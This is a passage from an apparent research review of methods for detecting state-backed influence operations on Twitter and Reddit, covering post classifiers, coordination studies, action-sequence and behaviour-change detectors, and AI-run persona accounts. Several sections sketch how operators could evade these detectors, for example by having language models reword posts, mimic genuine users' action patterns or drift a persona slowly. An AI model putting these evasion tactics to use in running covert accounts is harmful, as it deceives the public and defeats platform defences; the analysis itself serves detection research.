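In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) analysed individual posts containing a link, rather than groups or accounts. They used 7.2 million posts by about 8,000 Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan troll accounts on Twitter and Reddit, from late 2015 to 2019. The comparison posts came from average and politically engaged American users. Schoch and colleagues also criticise this choice of comparison users, because "politically engaged" meant only that a user followed at least three politicians.

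Some of the features in Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues' *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?* describe the post itself, such as its word count, its timing and whether it links to a news site. Others, called "metacontent", describe how the post relates to what everyone else is sharing. The paper gives the example of a link to a local news story. An ordinary user might mention the local mayor alongside it, while a troll in 2016 might mention Hillary Clinton, a suspicious pairing even though neither the link nor the name is suspicious alone.

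The researchers set five tasks:

1. Separate a campaign's posts from ordinary ones within the same month.
2. Find the campaign's posts in the following month.
3. Find posts by accounts that had not been active before.
4. Train on one of the platform's data releases and find trolls from another.
5. Train on one platform and find trolls on another.

*Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020) reports that the method worked in almost all of 463 tests. Venezuelan trolls were the easiest to find because they only retweeted certain people and topics. Russian trolls were the hardest, and they became harder to find over time, although they also posted less in 2018. The classifier performed worse the further ahead it had to predict.

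The decline over time makes sense because the clues kept changing. In early 2016, Russian trolls often linked to far-right sites in posts that otherwise did not fit such links. By early 2017, they stood out by linking to political websites in an odd way. Alizadeh and colleagues found no stable set of characteristics that would identify every campaign, but the procedure of collecting recent troll posts, comparing them with ordinary posts and relearning the differences remained useful. Some features can't be computed without recent examples, such as whether a link leads to one of the 25 political sites that trolls share most, and that list also goes out of date.

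*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* describes a partial remedy. The method divides each website's share of links in campaign posts by its share of links in ordinary users' posts, then discards websites with a very high ratio. This is meant to stop the classifier from simply memorising one campaign's favourite sources.

Monthly retraining also needs a monthly supply of identified trolls. Alizadeh and colleagues had one only in hindsight, because Twitter released the Russian accounts in October 2018, with posts going back to 2014. Buntain, one of the researchers, pointed out that banning accounts cuts off the supply and warns the operator. He suggested that platforms could secretly isolate the accounts instead, so that nobody sees their posts but they still provide training examples.

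All five tasks also tested the classifier on operators it had been trained on. Finding Russian trolls on Reddit after training on Russian trolls on Twitter is impressive, but the same organisation may have trained the staff on both platforms. The study shows that defenders can follow a known operator from month to month, but it did not test whether a classifier trained on Russian trolls would recognise Venezuelan ones.

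### Did states work together?

In *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) mapped every retweet, reply, mention and quote between accounts that Twitter had linked to different governments. They reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. If governments coordinate their campaigns, a detector trained on one government's campaign might recognise those of others.

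In one of their two main examples, they counted 6,469 interactions between 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts. Many of these interactions involved self-described "teams" with their own leaders, hashtags and emojis. The other example involved 329 Iranian and 54 Russian accounts, and about 97% of the activity was retweets of the Russian accounts. One of those accounts posed as the unofficial account of Tennessee Republicans.

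Wang and colleagues state that they assumed every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated. This is the study's weakness, because an Iranian operator looking for American political material could have retweeted the fake Tennessee account without knowing that Russians ran it. The cross-border activity was also small. Cuban accounts directed 6,649 interactions at other states' accounts, in a set of about 4.8 million tweets.

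The 2025 reassessment by Pantè and colleagues added the missing comparison with genuine users and found no significant link between any pair of states. To measure interaction, they took the share of a user's retweets or replies that went to the other state's accounts and multiplied it by the number of those interactions divided by the other state's original posts. A user who made ten retweets, five of them from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.025, while a user who made 1,000 retweets, five of them from a campaign with 10,000 posts, scores one ten-thousandth of that. The measure therefore gives little weight to busy accounts that happen to retweet a large campaign.

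Before the comparison with genuine users, Russia, China and Iran appeared to coordinate in the combined data. In the comparison, the state-linked accounts scored higher than the genuine users in only nine of the 197 tests. Even the strongest of these results, for Armenia and Russia, had a p-value of 0.39, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. The nine did not include the pairing of Cuba with Venezuela or of Russia with Iran.

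So the interactions that Wang and colleagues counted still stand, but they are much weaker evidence of a joint strategy. The reassessment doesn't rule out all cooperation, because it had control data for only seven of the thirteen states and its comparison of whole populations of accounts could miss a few that worked together.

Separate operations could develop the same fingerprint without colluding, because they all need to get many posts out of unmotivated staff. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, 2026) gives this idea some support. In archives of seven state campaigns, the language of individual accounts had drifted away from that of the 2016 trolls, but accounts within a campaign still coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched real users. The pattern also appeared in twelve further groups of countries. Together with the 74% that Schoch and colleagues found, this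 makes close coordination within a campaign a better candidate for a lasting fingerprint than wording or favourite websites.

Such a fingerprint would still be a trace of human labour. So would the consistent content that Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to low-skilled staff working to standard targets. An operator can use a language model to reword a message for every account at almost no cost, and a rule based on identical text would miss the reworded copies. Ferrara also warns that the campaigns in the archives followed scripts, and that an operator who used language models to learn from audience reactions would look measurably different.

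### Why the scores do not form a ranking

| Detector | What it labels | What was new in the test | Genuine comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 detector | An account | The campaign | Random users | 94% recall with the best training set |
| Vargas and colleagues | A group's activity over a week | The campaign and the comparison group | Politicians, security researchers, random users | 88% recall, 60% precision, F1 of 71% |
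| Schoch and colleagues | An account, by its matches with others | Everything, since the rule needs no training | Users with similar location, topics and activity | 74% recall on average |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A post with a link | The month, account, data release or platform | Average and politically engaged Americans | Worked in almost all of 463 tests |

The detectors with recall of 94% and 88% had very different false alarm rates, at most 1.75% for one and roughly 29% for the other. This difference does not show which features are better, because the 2024 detector was never tested on members of Congress and nobody knows how many of them it would have flagged.

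Whether error rates are measured per post or per account matters just as much. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts, and its errors are independent, a genuine user who posts 100 times has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. But a post detector can miss most of a troll's posts and still expose the account.

The length of the observation period can change a score even when the accounts and features stay the same. When Vargas and colleagues trained on two known campaigns, recall rose from 85% with daily networks to 97% with weekly networks.

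## Recognising Russian trolls on Reddit by their sequence of actions

Schneider and colleagues used the order of an account's actions to recognise trolls, since rewording a message does not change that order. They tested this method on Internet Research Agency trolls on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, where users start threads, comment on a thread's opening post, or reply to other people's comments.

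### From a history to a table

The method treats an account's history as a series of situations, called states, and what the account did in each, called actions. A behavioural policy is a table of how likely the account is to take each action in each state. The simplest way to fill in the table is to count:

probability of action *a* in state *s* = times the account took *a* in *s* / times it was in *s*

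Here are invented tables for two accounts, with the states and actions simplified:

| State | Account | Starts a thread | Comments on a post | Replies to a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just started a thread | newsflash88 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Has just started a thread | gardener_jo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Has just received a reply | newsflash88 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Has just received a reply | gardener_jo | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

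The account newsflash88 mostly starts threads, whether or not anyone has replied to it. The account gardener_jo usually responds when someone replies to it. Neither table includes the topics or text of the accounts' posts.

The real tables have 12 states and 6 actions, following a scheme from *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The states record whether the account has just started a thread, commented, replied or received a reply, and whether it had been active before. The actions are starting a thread, commenting on a post, waiting for a reply, and three kinds of reply: agreeing, neutral and disagreeing. This gives 72 numbers per account, which the researchers passed to a random forest.

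The method uses some content, because a language model classifies whether each reply agrees with the message it answers. The researchers trained that model on discussions from five subreddits, including r/Brexit and r/Republican. Detecting a campaign in Arabic would require a different model.

### What imitation and rewards add to counting

Counting works badly for short histories. If an account has been in a state only once, the action it took that time gets a probability of 100% in its table, and if it has never been in the state, that state's row is empty. Schneider and colleagues therefore also tried two methods that estimate the table indirectly.

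Imitation learning trains a program to behave like the account. In GAIL, the version the study used, one program imitates the account while another tries to tell the imitation from the account's real behaviour. The imitator improves until the other program can no longer tell the difference. The imitator can then also suggest what the account would do in states the account has seldom been in.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the account acts as if some states were rewarding, and estimates the rewards that best explain its choices. For example, an account that keeps starting threads and ignores every answer behaves as if receiving replies were worth little to it. The method then uses the estimated rewards to calculate a new table in which actions that lead to more reward are more likely. The estimated rewards only summarise behaviour, and several different sets can explain the same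 history equally well.

### Ninety-nine trolls and their matches

The troll accounts came from a list of 944 that Reddit published in April 2018. Schneider and colleagues found no activity for 797 of them and dropped others with fewer than ten interactions, which left 99. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) had 335 troll accounts with posts from the same source, so the 99 may be an incomplete sample of the active trolls.

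The dataset covers 12,064 users (99 trolls and 11,965 genuine accounts) and more than 38 million steps of activity between 2015 and 2018. For each test, the researchers paired every troll with one genuine account that had a history of similar length, then ran three-fold cross-validation on these roughly 198 accounts. They repeated this 25 times with new genuine accounts but the same 99 trolls.

Pairing by length removes an easy clue. In *TROLLMAGNIFIER*, trolls averaged 21 comments, compared with 300 for random accounts from the same subreddits, so a detector could have done well just by counting comments.

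The pairing did not account for where people posted. The genuine users came from 15 subreddits about news, political ideology, human rights and sexual identity, while the trolls were also active in subreddits about police misconduct, cryptocurrency and funny pictures. People probably start more threads in a subreddit for sharing pictures than in one for arguing about politics, so the detector may have partly learned differences between subreddits rather than between trolls and genuine users.

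### Scores after three actions and after thousands

The researchers compared the tables with a detector based on text. It used a language model to turn each post into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, then averaged them for each account. The scores are macro-F1:

| Input to the classifier | First three actions | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Table from counting | 91.4% | 93.9% |
| Table from GAIL | 88.9% | 94.9% |
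| Table from inverse reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Text | 74.2% | 91.2% |

With equal numbers of trolls and genuine users, a score of 94.9% means the forest misclassified about ten accounts in 198. Classifying by actions is modestly more accurate than classifying by text for whole histories, but much more accurate after three actions, when there is little text to judge.

The more elaborate methods hardly improved on counting. GAIL was one point better on whole histories and worse on short ones. It also needed tuning. Its scores ranged from 90% to 96% across 36 combinations of settings, and more than half were below counting's 93.9%.

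Even the table may be more than the detector needs. The researchers also tested a simpler method called BLOC, in a version that counted new threads, comments and replies, together with rough lengths of the pauses between them. After ten actions it scored 89.8%, while the three kinds of table scored between 89.5% and 90.2%. BLOC did this without knowing who had replied to the account or whether anyone agreed. (The main text of the paper gives the tables at least 92.4% for ten to twenty actions, which does not match this detailed breakdown.)

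In the same breakdown, the detector wrongly flagged 8.5% of genuine users after ten actions with GAIL and 11.8% with counting. The 2024 Twitter detector's highest rate was 1.75%, although it had entire histories and was tested on different genuine users. Acting against accounts after only a few posts would stop trolls early, but at these rates it would also affect about one in ten genuine newcomers.

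### Trolls start threads, other people reply

Three actions were often enough to recognise a troll, because many trolls started several threads in a row before doing anything else, while new users usually begin by replying in an existing discussion.

Schneider and colleagues sorted the trolls into three groups by their GAIL tables. In the largest, with 50 accounts, the typical troll started a thread in 85% of its actions. Another 31 accounts mainly commented on opening posts. The remaining 18 looked more like ordinary users, but they still started threads in 34% of their actions, compared with 5% for similarly active genuine users. Replies were scarce in all three groups. In *TROLLMAGNIFIER*, trolls also favoured starting threads, averaging 42 threads and 21 comments, while random accounts averaged 32 threads and 300 comments.

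This may be because replying takes more effort. A paid worker can post a link in seconds, but to reply they must read what somebody wrote and answer it in convincing English.

The trolls' timing was also unusual. They posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for genuine users, and 4.4% of their pauses lasted more than 72 hours, compared with 1.3%. Their activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which Schneider and colleagues interpret as an attempt to reach Americans in the morning, but those hours were also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the agency had its office. The tables contain no clock times or pauses, so these differences did not contribute directly to the 94.9%.

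### The three accounts it always missed

The detector consistently classified three of the 99 trolls as genuine. All three mostly replied to other people. For one of them, 77.5% of actions were replies, 18.4% were comments on posts and 4.1% were new threads, which is slightly below the typical share for genuine users.

Schneider and colleagues read the three accounts' posts and found no clear sign of a state campaign. They suggest that trolls may have used the accounts as personal or cover accounts, that Reddit may have had other evidence, such as IP addresses, or that Reddit may have made a mistake.

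Reddit certainly made some mistakes. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) describes four accounts that Reddit took off the list and unbanned within days. Three belonged to a user in the Russian city of Omsk, who had posted about a video game and growing roses from one of them. The fourth belonged to an American living in Georgia, who had warned Twitter about one of the agency's hoaxes in 2014. Schneider and colleagues started from 944 names, the length of the list before these corrections, so they may have checked these four. The detector was right about the accounts it missed if they belonged to real people, but if they belonged to trolls, replying was enough to evade it.

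### Random actions and stolen accounts

The researchers tested how faulty data affects the detector by replacing a share of each history's actions with random ones. Scores fell slowly and were still above 80% when half the actions were random. Counting was affected least, scoring 90.9% with 40% of the actions replaced.

This is weak evidence about deliberate evasion, because random actions do not make a troll look ordinary. If an account starts a thread in 85% of its actions, and half its actions are replaced with random choices among the six options, it will still start a thread about 51% of the time. The same change raises an ordinary user's share from 5% to only 11%. A troll trying to hide would replace threads with replies, which the researchers did not test.

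They simulated account takeovers with artificial histories of 100 actions each. The program drew the early actions from a genuine user's table and the rest from a troll's, as if a troll had stolen the account partway through. For comparison, it drew other histories entirely from genuine users' tables. The text detector received real posts by the same users.

When 10% of the history was genuine, the table from counting scored 90.1% and text 88.1%. At 50%, the table lost its lead, scoring 86.1% to text's 86.6%, and its results varied much more from run to run. Yet such a history still contains 50 troll actions, far more than the three that had been enough to recognise most trolls. Averaging over the whole history obscured them, and comparing the account's early and late actions might have revealed the switch.

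### Action sequences on Twitter, and the missing test

Schneider and colleagues continued work that began on Twitter. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) estimated the rewards that Russian trolls and other users seemed to respond to in 2016. Its detector reached an AUC of 89.1%. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random troll above a random genuine account, so guessing scores 50%.

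*Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network that processes sequences. The method divided an account's history into overlapping stretches of 200 steps, classified each as troll-like or not, and gave the account a "Troll Score", the share of its stretches classified as troll-like. On 342 Russian trolls and 1,981 other users, the method reached an AUC of 90.5%.

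The steps included reactions from other people, such as being retweeted. When Ezzeddine and colleagues removed these reactions, the AUC for classifying single stretches fell from about 99% to about 82%. In their published counts, roughly 88% of the steps in the trolls' sequences were reactions that the account received and did nothing about, compared with about 8% for other users. The network may therefore have learned partly how much attention these successful trolls attracted, and a new account that nobody retweets would not show that pattern.

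Trolls who joined conversations were harder to recognise on Twitter too. Of the 20 trolls in the group that often replied to or mentioned others, 60% had a Troll Score below 0.8, compared with about 20% of the other trolls.

On Twitter, detectors based on text worked better than those based on behaviour. Two text detectors reached AUCs above 99% on the same Russian trolls, perhaps because they picked up mistakes typical of Russian speakers. The researchers in the Reddit study had not adapted their general text detector to trolls, so its worse performance does not show that behaviour identifies trolls better than text does. Ezzeddine and colleagues argue for using behaviour because language models can remove the mistakes, while behaviour is harder to imitate.

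Ezzeddine and colleagues also tested their method on 145 accounts from several countries' campaigns, mostly linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda, that had discussed the 2020 US election. AUC fell to 80.1%, slightly below the 81.8% of Luceri and colleagues' older method, while the language detectors stayed above 96%. They regard this as a sign that their approach generalises, but they appear to have trained the network again on accounts from the same mixture of campaigns, so the test did not show whether it could recognise a campaign absent from its training data.

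Nobody has yet run that test on the Reddit detector either, for example by training it on Russian trolls and trying it on Iranian ones. Every troll in the study came from one list, one operator and one platform, and the study always trained the forest on 66 of them and tested whether it could find the other 33. This is easier than detecting an unseen campaign, so its 94.9% is not comparable with the 94% recall that the 2024 detector achieved on unseen campaigns. Schneider and colleagues call their framework "platform-agnostic", meaning that researchers could define states and actions for any site that shows who posted what and when. They acknowledge that each new platform would need its own definitions or some way of transferring what the detector has learned.

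### Accounts that can afford to reply

If Russian trolls avoided replies because replies took effort, operators who use a language model don't have that reason. The model can write a fitting reply to a comment in seconds, in whatever language the comment is written.

One AI-run network already worked this way. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) found at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write political replies to real people's posts. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), the network only replied, and it joined conversations about sports to look more legitimate. A detector trained on Internet Research Agency accounts to look for accounts that start threads would probably miss accounts like these, much as it missed the three on Reddit.

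Only ever replying is unusual too, since most people occasionally post something of their own. A detector trained on this network could learn to flag accounts that never start a thread, but the operator could then tell the accounts to start one now and then.

In the takeover simulation, the researchers generated the "genuine" histories by drawing actions from real users' tables. An operator could do the same by computing such tables from public Reddit histories, having a program draw each action from them, and having a language model write the posts. A detector that used only the table could not distinguish this account from the person it copied, although timing, wording or links to other accounts might still reveal it. But the account would have to spread its message mainly through replies, because genuine users start threads in only about 5% of their actions. The network on X also relied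 mainly on replies, and Axios reports that its posts got relatively little engagement.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for accounts run by language models, assumes that these accounts often post, retweet and reply in rapid, regular patterns. It measures how much a compression program can shrink an account's sequence of actions, because repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. This could catch careless operators, but the regularity comes from the program that schedules the actions, and an operator can make that program less regular without changing the language model.

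Testing any of this on Reddit would require a set of accounts known to be AI-operated and covert. The largest recent collection of Reddit bots, in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026), has 3,389 accounts that users had identified as bots. It is of little help here because it includes only accounts with at least ten votes on whether they were a "good bot" or a "bad bot". Covert bots may delete their accounts before they get that many votes, and a bot that passes as a person gets none.

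## Using an account's change of behaviour as the signal

If an operator changes an account's habits between campaigns, the old habits are a poor guide to the account, but the change itself might expose it. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested this idea on Twitter by measuring how much each account's behaviour differed from one stretch of activity to the next, whatever the behaviour was. Among the detectors tested on human-run campaigns, theirs comes closest to addressing the case of the football fan who now argues about an election.

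### From posts to 20 numbers

The method starts by writing an account's history as strings of symbols in a notation called BLOC, which comes from *A language framework for modeling social media account behavior* (Nwala, Flammini and Menczer, 2023). The simpler method tried on the Reddit trolls also uses BLOC. One string lists the account's actions, such as T for a new post, r for a retweet and p for a reply, with other symbols for pauses. A second string lists what each post contains: t for text, H for a hashtag, U for a link, E for an image or video, and m for a mention. BLOC doesn't record the words or the topic.

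Suppose an account posts a message, replies to someone and retweets something in quick succession, then returns three hours later and retweets three more times. Its action string is Tpr, a long pause, then rrr. The program cuts the string at every pause longer than a set time, such as an hour, so each piece is one session. It then compares each session with the next.

The comparison relies on file compression, which TRACE-Bot also uses to measure repetition. If two pieces are alike, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. If C₁ and C₂ are the compressed sizes of the two pieces and C₁₂ is the compressed size of both joined together, then

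distance = (C₁₂ − the smaller of C₁ and C₂) / the larger of C₁ and C₂

If the pieces compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 60 bytes when joined, the distance is (60 − 40) / 50 = 0.4. If they had nothing in common, the joined string would compress to about 90 bytes and the distance would be 1. Two identical pieces would have a distance close to 0.

The formula works less well on short sessions because a compressor adds a few bytes to every file. With zlib, the paper's example compressor, two pieces of three symbols take 11 bytes each when compressed separately and 14 bytes when compressed together, so their distance is only 0.27 even if they share no symbols. The measured change therefore depends partly on how much an account posts in one sitting.

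Finally, the program sorts an account's distances into bins, ten for actions and ten for content, and counts how many fall into each. These counts are the account's 20 features. To classify an account, the program finds up to ten labelled accounts with the most similar features and assigns the majority label.

Ariyarathne and colleagues also tried cutting the strings by week or after every four symbols, comparing each piece with the account's entire earlier history (the "cumulative" version), and replacing compression with a distance based on how often each symbol pattern occurs.

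### How much people and bots change

Genuine accounts changed moderately, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3 across several collections of human accounts. Bots varied much more. In some collections they hardly changed, as one would expect from a script that repeats itself, while in others they changed drastically. The researchers suggest that operators had repurposed the bots that changed drastically or were trying to evade detection, but they did not trace individual accounts to check.

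On 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts, the best version had an F1 of 86% using 20 numbers, compared with 92% for Botometer, which uses more than a thousand features. That is a good result, but the researchers split the accounts at random, which makes the test easier.

### The results on 32 campaigns

For the second task, the researchers used 32 state-linked campaigns from Twitter's archive, each with equal numbers of campaign and control accounts. They compared their method with three others, which look for accounts that post at the same times, use the same hashtag sequences or retweet the same posts. The table gives F1 for four campaigns and the average for all 32. The numbers of accounts come from Nwala and colleagues, who selected campaign accounts in the same way.

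| Campaign | Campaign accounts | Behaviour change | Posting times | Hashtags | Shared retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 11 | 71% | 81% | 67% | 73% |
| Spain | 215 | 81% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| Venezuela, second set | 71 | 100% | 84% | 58% | 0% |
| China, first set | 11 | 100% | 65% | 59% | 0% |
| Average of 32 | | 88% | 76% | 56% | 53% |

Behaviour change gave the best score in 24 of the 32 campaigns. Its advantage was largest where the accounts left none of the traces that another method needed. For example, a detector of shared retweets finds nothing if a campaign's accounts never retweet the same posts. However, some of the other methods were weak. Hashtags and shared retweets both had an average F1 below 67%, which is the score from flagging every account when half of them are fake.

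The accuracy range of 71% to 100% is less informative than it looks, partly because fourteen of the campaigns, including Qatar and the first Chinese set, had fewer than 20 accounts. With 11 campaign accounts and 11 controls, one misclassified account lowers accuracy by almost five points. The researchers also tested eight versions, whose average accuracy ranged from 73% to 88%. They picked the best version and the best number of neighbours after seeing the results, which would not be possible with a new campaign.

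Part of the method's success could come from the control accounts' shorter records. Ariyarathne and colleagues used the data of Seckin and colleagues, who kept at most 100 posts per control account. In the first Chinese set, campaign accounts average about 2,700 posts and controls 42. Ariyarathne and colleagues used only certain weeks of each campaign, which reduces this gap but probably doesn't close it. An account with two distances, the minimum they accepted, can have only 0%, 50% or 100% of its distances in any bin, whereas a long record spreads across many bins. The classifier could therefore be separating long records from short ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is even wider in the Qatari set, where the method did worst. Cutting the campaign accounts' records in the same way as the controls' would show how much of the 88% remains.

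### Alike within a campaign, different between campaigns

The most important finding for campaign-agnostic detection is that accounts' patterns of change were very similar within a campaign, which Ariyarathne and colleagues interpret as a lack of independence, but differed between campaigns. Their charts show this for the four largest campaigns. In one from China, the troll accounts' actions varied quite differently from the controls', while in one from Venezuela and one from Uganda they varied much as the controls' did.

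Ariyarathne and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, which withholds one account, trains on all the others and repeats this for every account. They took the procedure from the earlier BLOC study, which ran it separately within each campaign, and they likewise report one score per campaign. The program could therefore recognise an account by its resemblance to others in the same campaign. When it classified one of the 11 Qatari trolls, for example, the other ten were among the labelled accounts.

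The 88% result shows that a defender who has already identified most of a campaign can use behaviour change to find the rest. It is not evidence that the method works on an unseen campaign, and differences between campaigns are a reason to expect worse results there. If Spanish trolls change in one way and Ugandan trolls in another, a Ugandan troll's nearest neighbours in a Spanish training set could well be genuine users.

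The missing test would be simple to run on the same data by training on 31 campaigns, testing on the remaining one, and repeating for each campaign. Xiong and colleagues also recommend training on older activity and testing on newer activity, because detectors often fail as fake personas evolve. Nwala and colleagues saw signs of this within two Iranian campaigns, where adding later weeks of data made the accounts harder to detect, perhaps because the operators had changed how they worked.

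A more promising use of the findings is to train a detector only on genuine accounts. If genuine people change in similar ways everywhere, the detector could learn that normal range and flag every account outside it. It would be campaign-agnostic because it would need no troll examples. Nobody has tested such a detector on these campaigns. It would miss trolls whose changes look normal, as some of the Venezuelan and Ugandan accounts' did, and it would flag genuine people who change a lot.

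### Switching purpose before AI

*Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) defines misleading repurposing as giving an account a new identity or purpose while misleading the public about its history. The usual motive is to keep the followers. One Turkish account posed as an attractive woman and posted romantic quotations until it had 40,000 followers. Its owner sold it on an underground forum, and the buyer deleted the old tweets, renamed the account and used it to attack an election-monitoring group in 2015. A Russian troll account called "Pen_Air" became "Blacks4DTrump", grew from 1,200 followers to 9,000, then deleted everything and returned as a far-right American.

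To find more cases, the researchers compared old and new snapshots of profiles in a 1% archive of tweets. They estimated that about 106,500 of 1.57 million popular accounts active in early 2020 had been through such a change. The estimate is rough because, in tests, versions of their classifier wrongly flagged 35% to 55% of popular accounts that had drastically changed their names and descriptions for other reasons.

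The classifier generalised poorly from trolls to the general public. A simple rule, which flagged any account whose name and description had both changed almost completely, achieved an F1 of 92% on state-linked accounts but raised many false alarms on ordinary ones. A troll account that changes its whole profile has nearly always been repurposed, but other people change theirs for many reasons.

Elmas and colleagues documented two habits that would make a change of behaviour harder to detect. About a third of the repurposed accounts had deleted tweets when they changed names, compared with 5% of the other renamed accounts, so an outsider who collects the posts afterwards may find no earlier behaviour to compare with the new. State-linked accounts also tended to lie dormant before the switch, so their last old posts might fall outside the weeks a researcher examines.

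The best version of the behaviour-change method is also badly suited to finding a single switch. Suppose an account has 101 sessions and changes purpose after the fiftieth. Comparing each session with the next gives 100 distances, and only one of them spans the switch. The other 99 describe ordinary variation, so the switch moves only 1% of the distances to a different bin. Averaging similarly hid the switch in the takeover simulations on Reddit. This version mostly measures how much an account's behaviour varies from session to session. The cumulative version should respond for longer, because it compares every later session with a history that includes the old purpose. It averaged 86% on the campaigns, so using it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

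### Innocent reasons for an abrupt change

Genuine accounts change abruptly too. People marry and take a new name, start a job and post mostly about work, or post about politics for the month before an election. Elmas and colleagues found teenage pop fans who kept rewriting their profiles to show their admiration in different ways. Companies rebrand, as musical.ly did when it became TikTok, and the @POTUS account passes to each new US president. Someone who runs a page of cat videos may sell it to someone who wants a fitness page, and the followers may feel cheated even though the sale isn't part of an influence campaign.

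An account's behaviour can also change because its owner connects a new app that posts for them, and the app's messages may look nothing like the owner's earlier ones. COMPA, a system for finding hijacked accounts described in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), had to handle such changes. It learned each user's normal behaviour, grouped similar messages from many accounts, and raised an alarm only if a large share of the messages in a group were out of character for their senders. It also disregarded messages from popular apps.

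Requiring many accounts to change behaviour together rules out most personal causes, such as a new job, because these rarely lead a few hundred people to post the same message on the same day. Elections are harder to rule out because they change many people's behaviour at once. COMPA's first step depends on similar wording, so it could miss messages that a language model had reworded.

### An AI account that changes too little

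An AI-operated account that keeps one persona might stand out by changing too little, as some scripted bots did. Studies of Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents, disagree about whether this is likely. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats regular gaps between posts as a sign that an agent is acting without human prompting. But *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular gaps for 99 of the 100 most active agents it examined. Those agents still looked automated because they often acted again within a minute. Neither study's agents were trying to pass as human.

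AI accounts may also change their behaviour without being told to. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents on Chirper.ai, a network where every user is an AI agent, changed their behaviour through exposure to what other agents did.

### A new persona for each campaign

When an operator gives a model a new persona, its writing should change sharply. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Five of them used the same model and schedule and differed only in a text file describing their personality. An agent told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9 words per message, while one designed to explain things averaged 261. A quarrelsome agent asked about 23 questions per hundred sentences, and the terse one asked none.

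In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found a similarly strong effect in the laboratory. They gave seven models personas with different degrees of ADHD and had other models rate how strongly the symptoms showed in short descriptions of a working day. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in the ratings, and the choice of model explained less than 3%. An operator who wants an account to seem like someone else may therefore achieve more by rewriting the instructions than by switching to another company's model.

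However, BLOC would miss most of these differences. It records any text-only message as t, whether the message has 9 words or 261 and whether it is a question or a statement. Wilson and colleagues' agents also all followed the same routine in every session: check for replies, read the feed, comment on three posts, vote, follow other agents and perhaps post. If an operator changed the persona but kept the routine, the action string might hardly change.

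The same applies to the football fan account, whose topic, language and hours have all changed. BLOC records pauses, but not clock times, topic or language. The detector would flag the new campaign only if it changed the mix of actions or content, for example by adding links and hashtags or replacing replies with retweets. Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest adding topic changes in future, and their method could use a richer notation than BLOC. Adding topic would also make the detector more likely to flag the hobbyist who starts posting about politics before an election.

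The evidence for a sharp change is indirect. Wilson and colleagues compared agents with different personas but left changing an agent's persona partway through for later research, so they do not know whether its behaviour would shift at once or gradually. In the behaviour-change study, the method had an F1 of 94% on the fox8 botnet, but this was the study's only source of AI-written accounts, so the result cannot show what happens when an operator moves an account to another campaign.

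### A slow drift

An operator could also tell the model to change an account's behaviour slowly. Raising retweets from 10% to 80% of the account's posts over 50 sessions requires an increase of only 1.4 percentage points per session, far less than most people vary from day to day, so comparing neighbouring sessions would probably reveal nothing. The cumulative version has a better chance of detecting the change because the latest sessions would eventually differ from the long history before them, but much of the campaign might be over by then.

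Human operators have used a milder form of this tactic. Elmas and colleagues identified 43 Russian troll accounts that began with politically neutral profiles and later added a political stance. One example in their coding scheme is "Jenna The Traveler", who becomes the political enthusiast Jenna Abrams. They called the tactic stealthy but did not count it as misleading repurposing, because each account still appeared to belong to the same person. Their classifier therefore learned not to flag such accounts.

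It is less certain whether a language model could follow a planned drift for months. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that personas fade on their own. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, the rating of a strong persona fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible correction, in which a second model regularly compares the latest messages with the intended persona and writes a short instruction for the next reply. An operator could use the same method while changing the intended persona slightly every week. Nobody has tested a behaviour-change detector on accounts run this way, or on accounts whose operator replaced the AI persona all at once.

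## The fox8 botnet and detectors made for AI-run accounts

The only accounts with AI-written posts in the behaviour-change study came from fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency sites in early 2023. Yang and Menczer (2023) described it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Researchers still use fox8 to test detectors for AI-run accounts, although it is now a historical case and its accounts were not AI-operated in the sense used here. ChatGPT wrote their posts and replies, but preset rules apparently determined when they posted, replied or retweeted.

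### Found through leaked refusals

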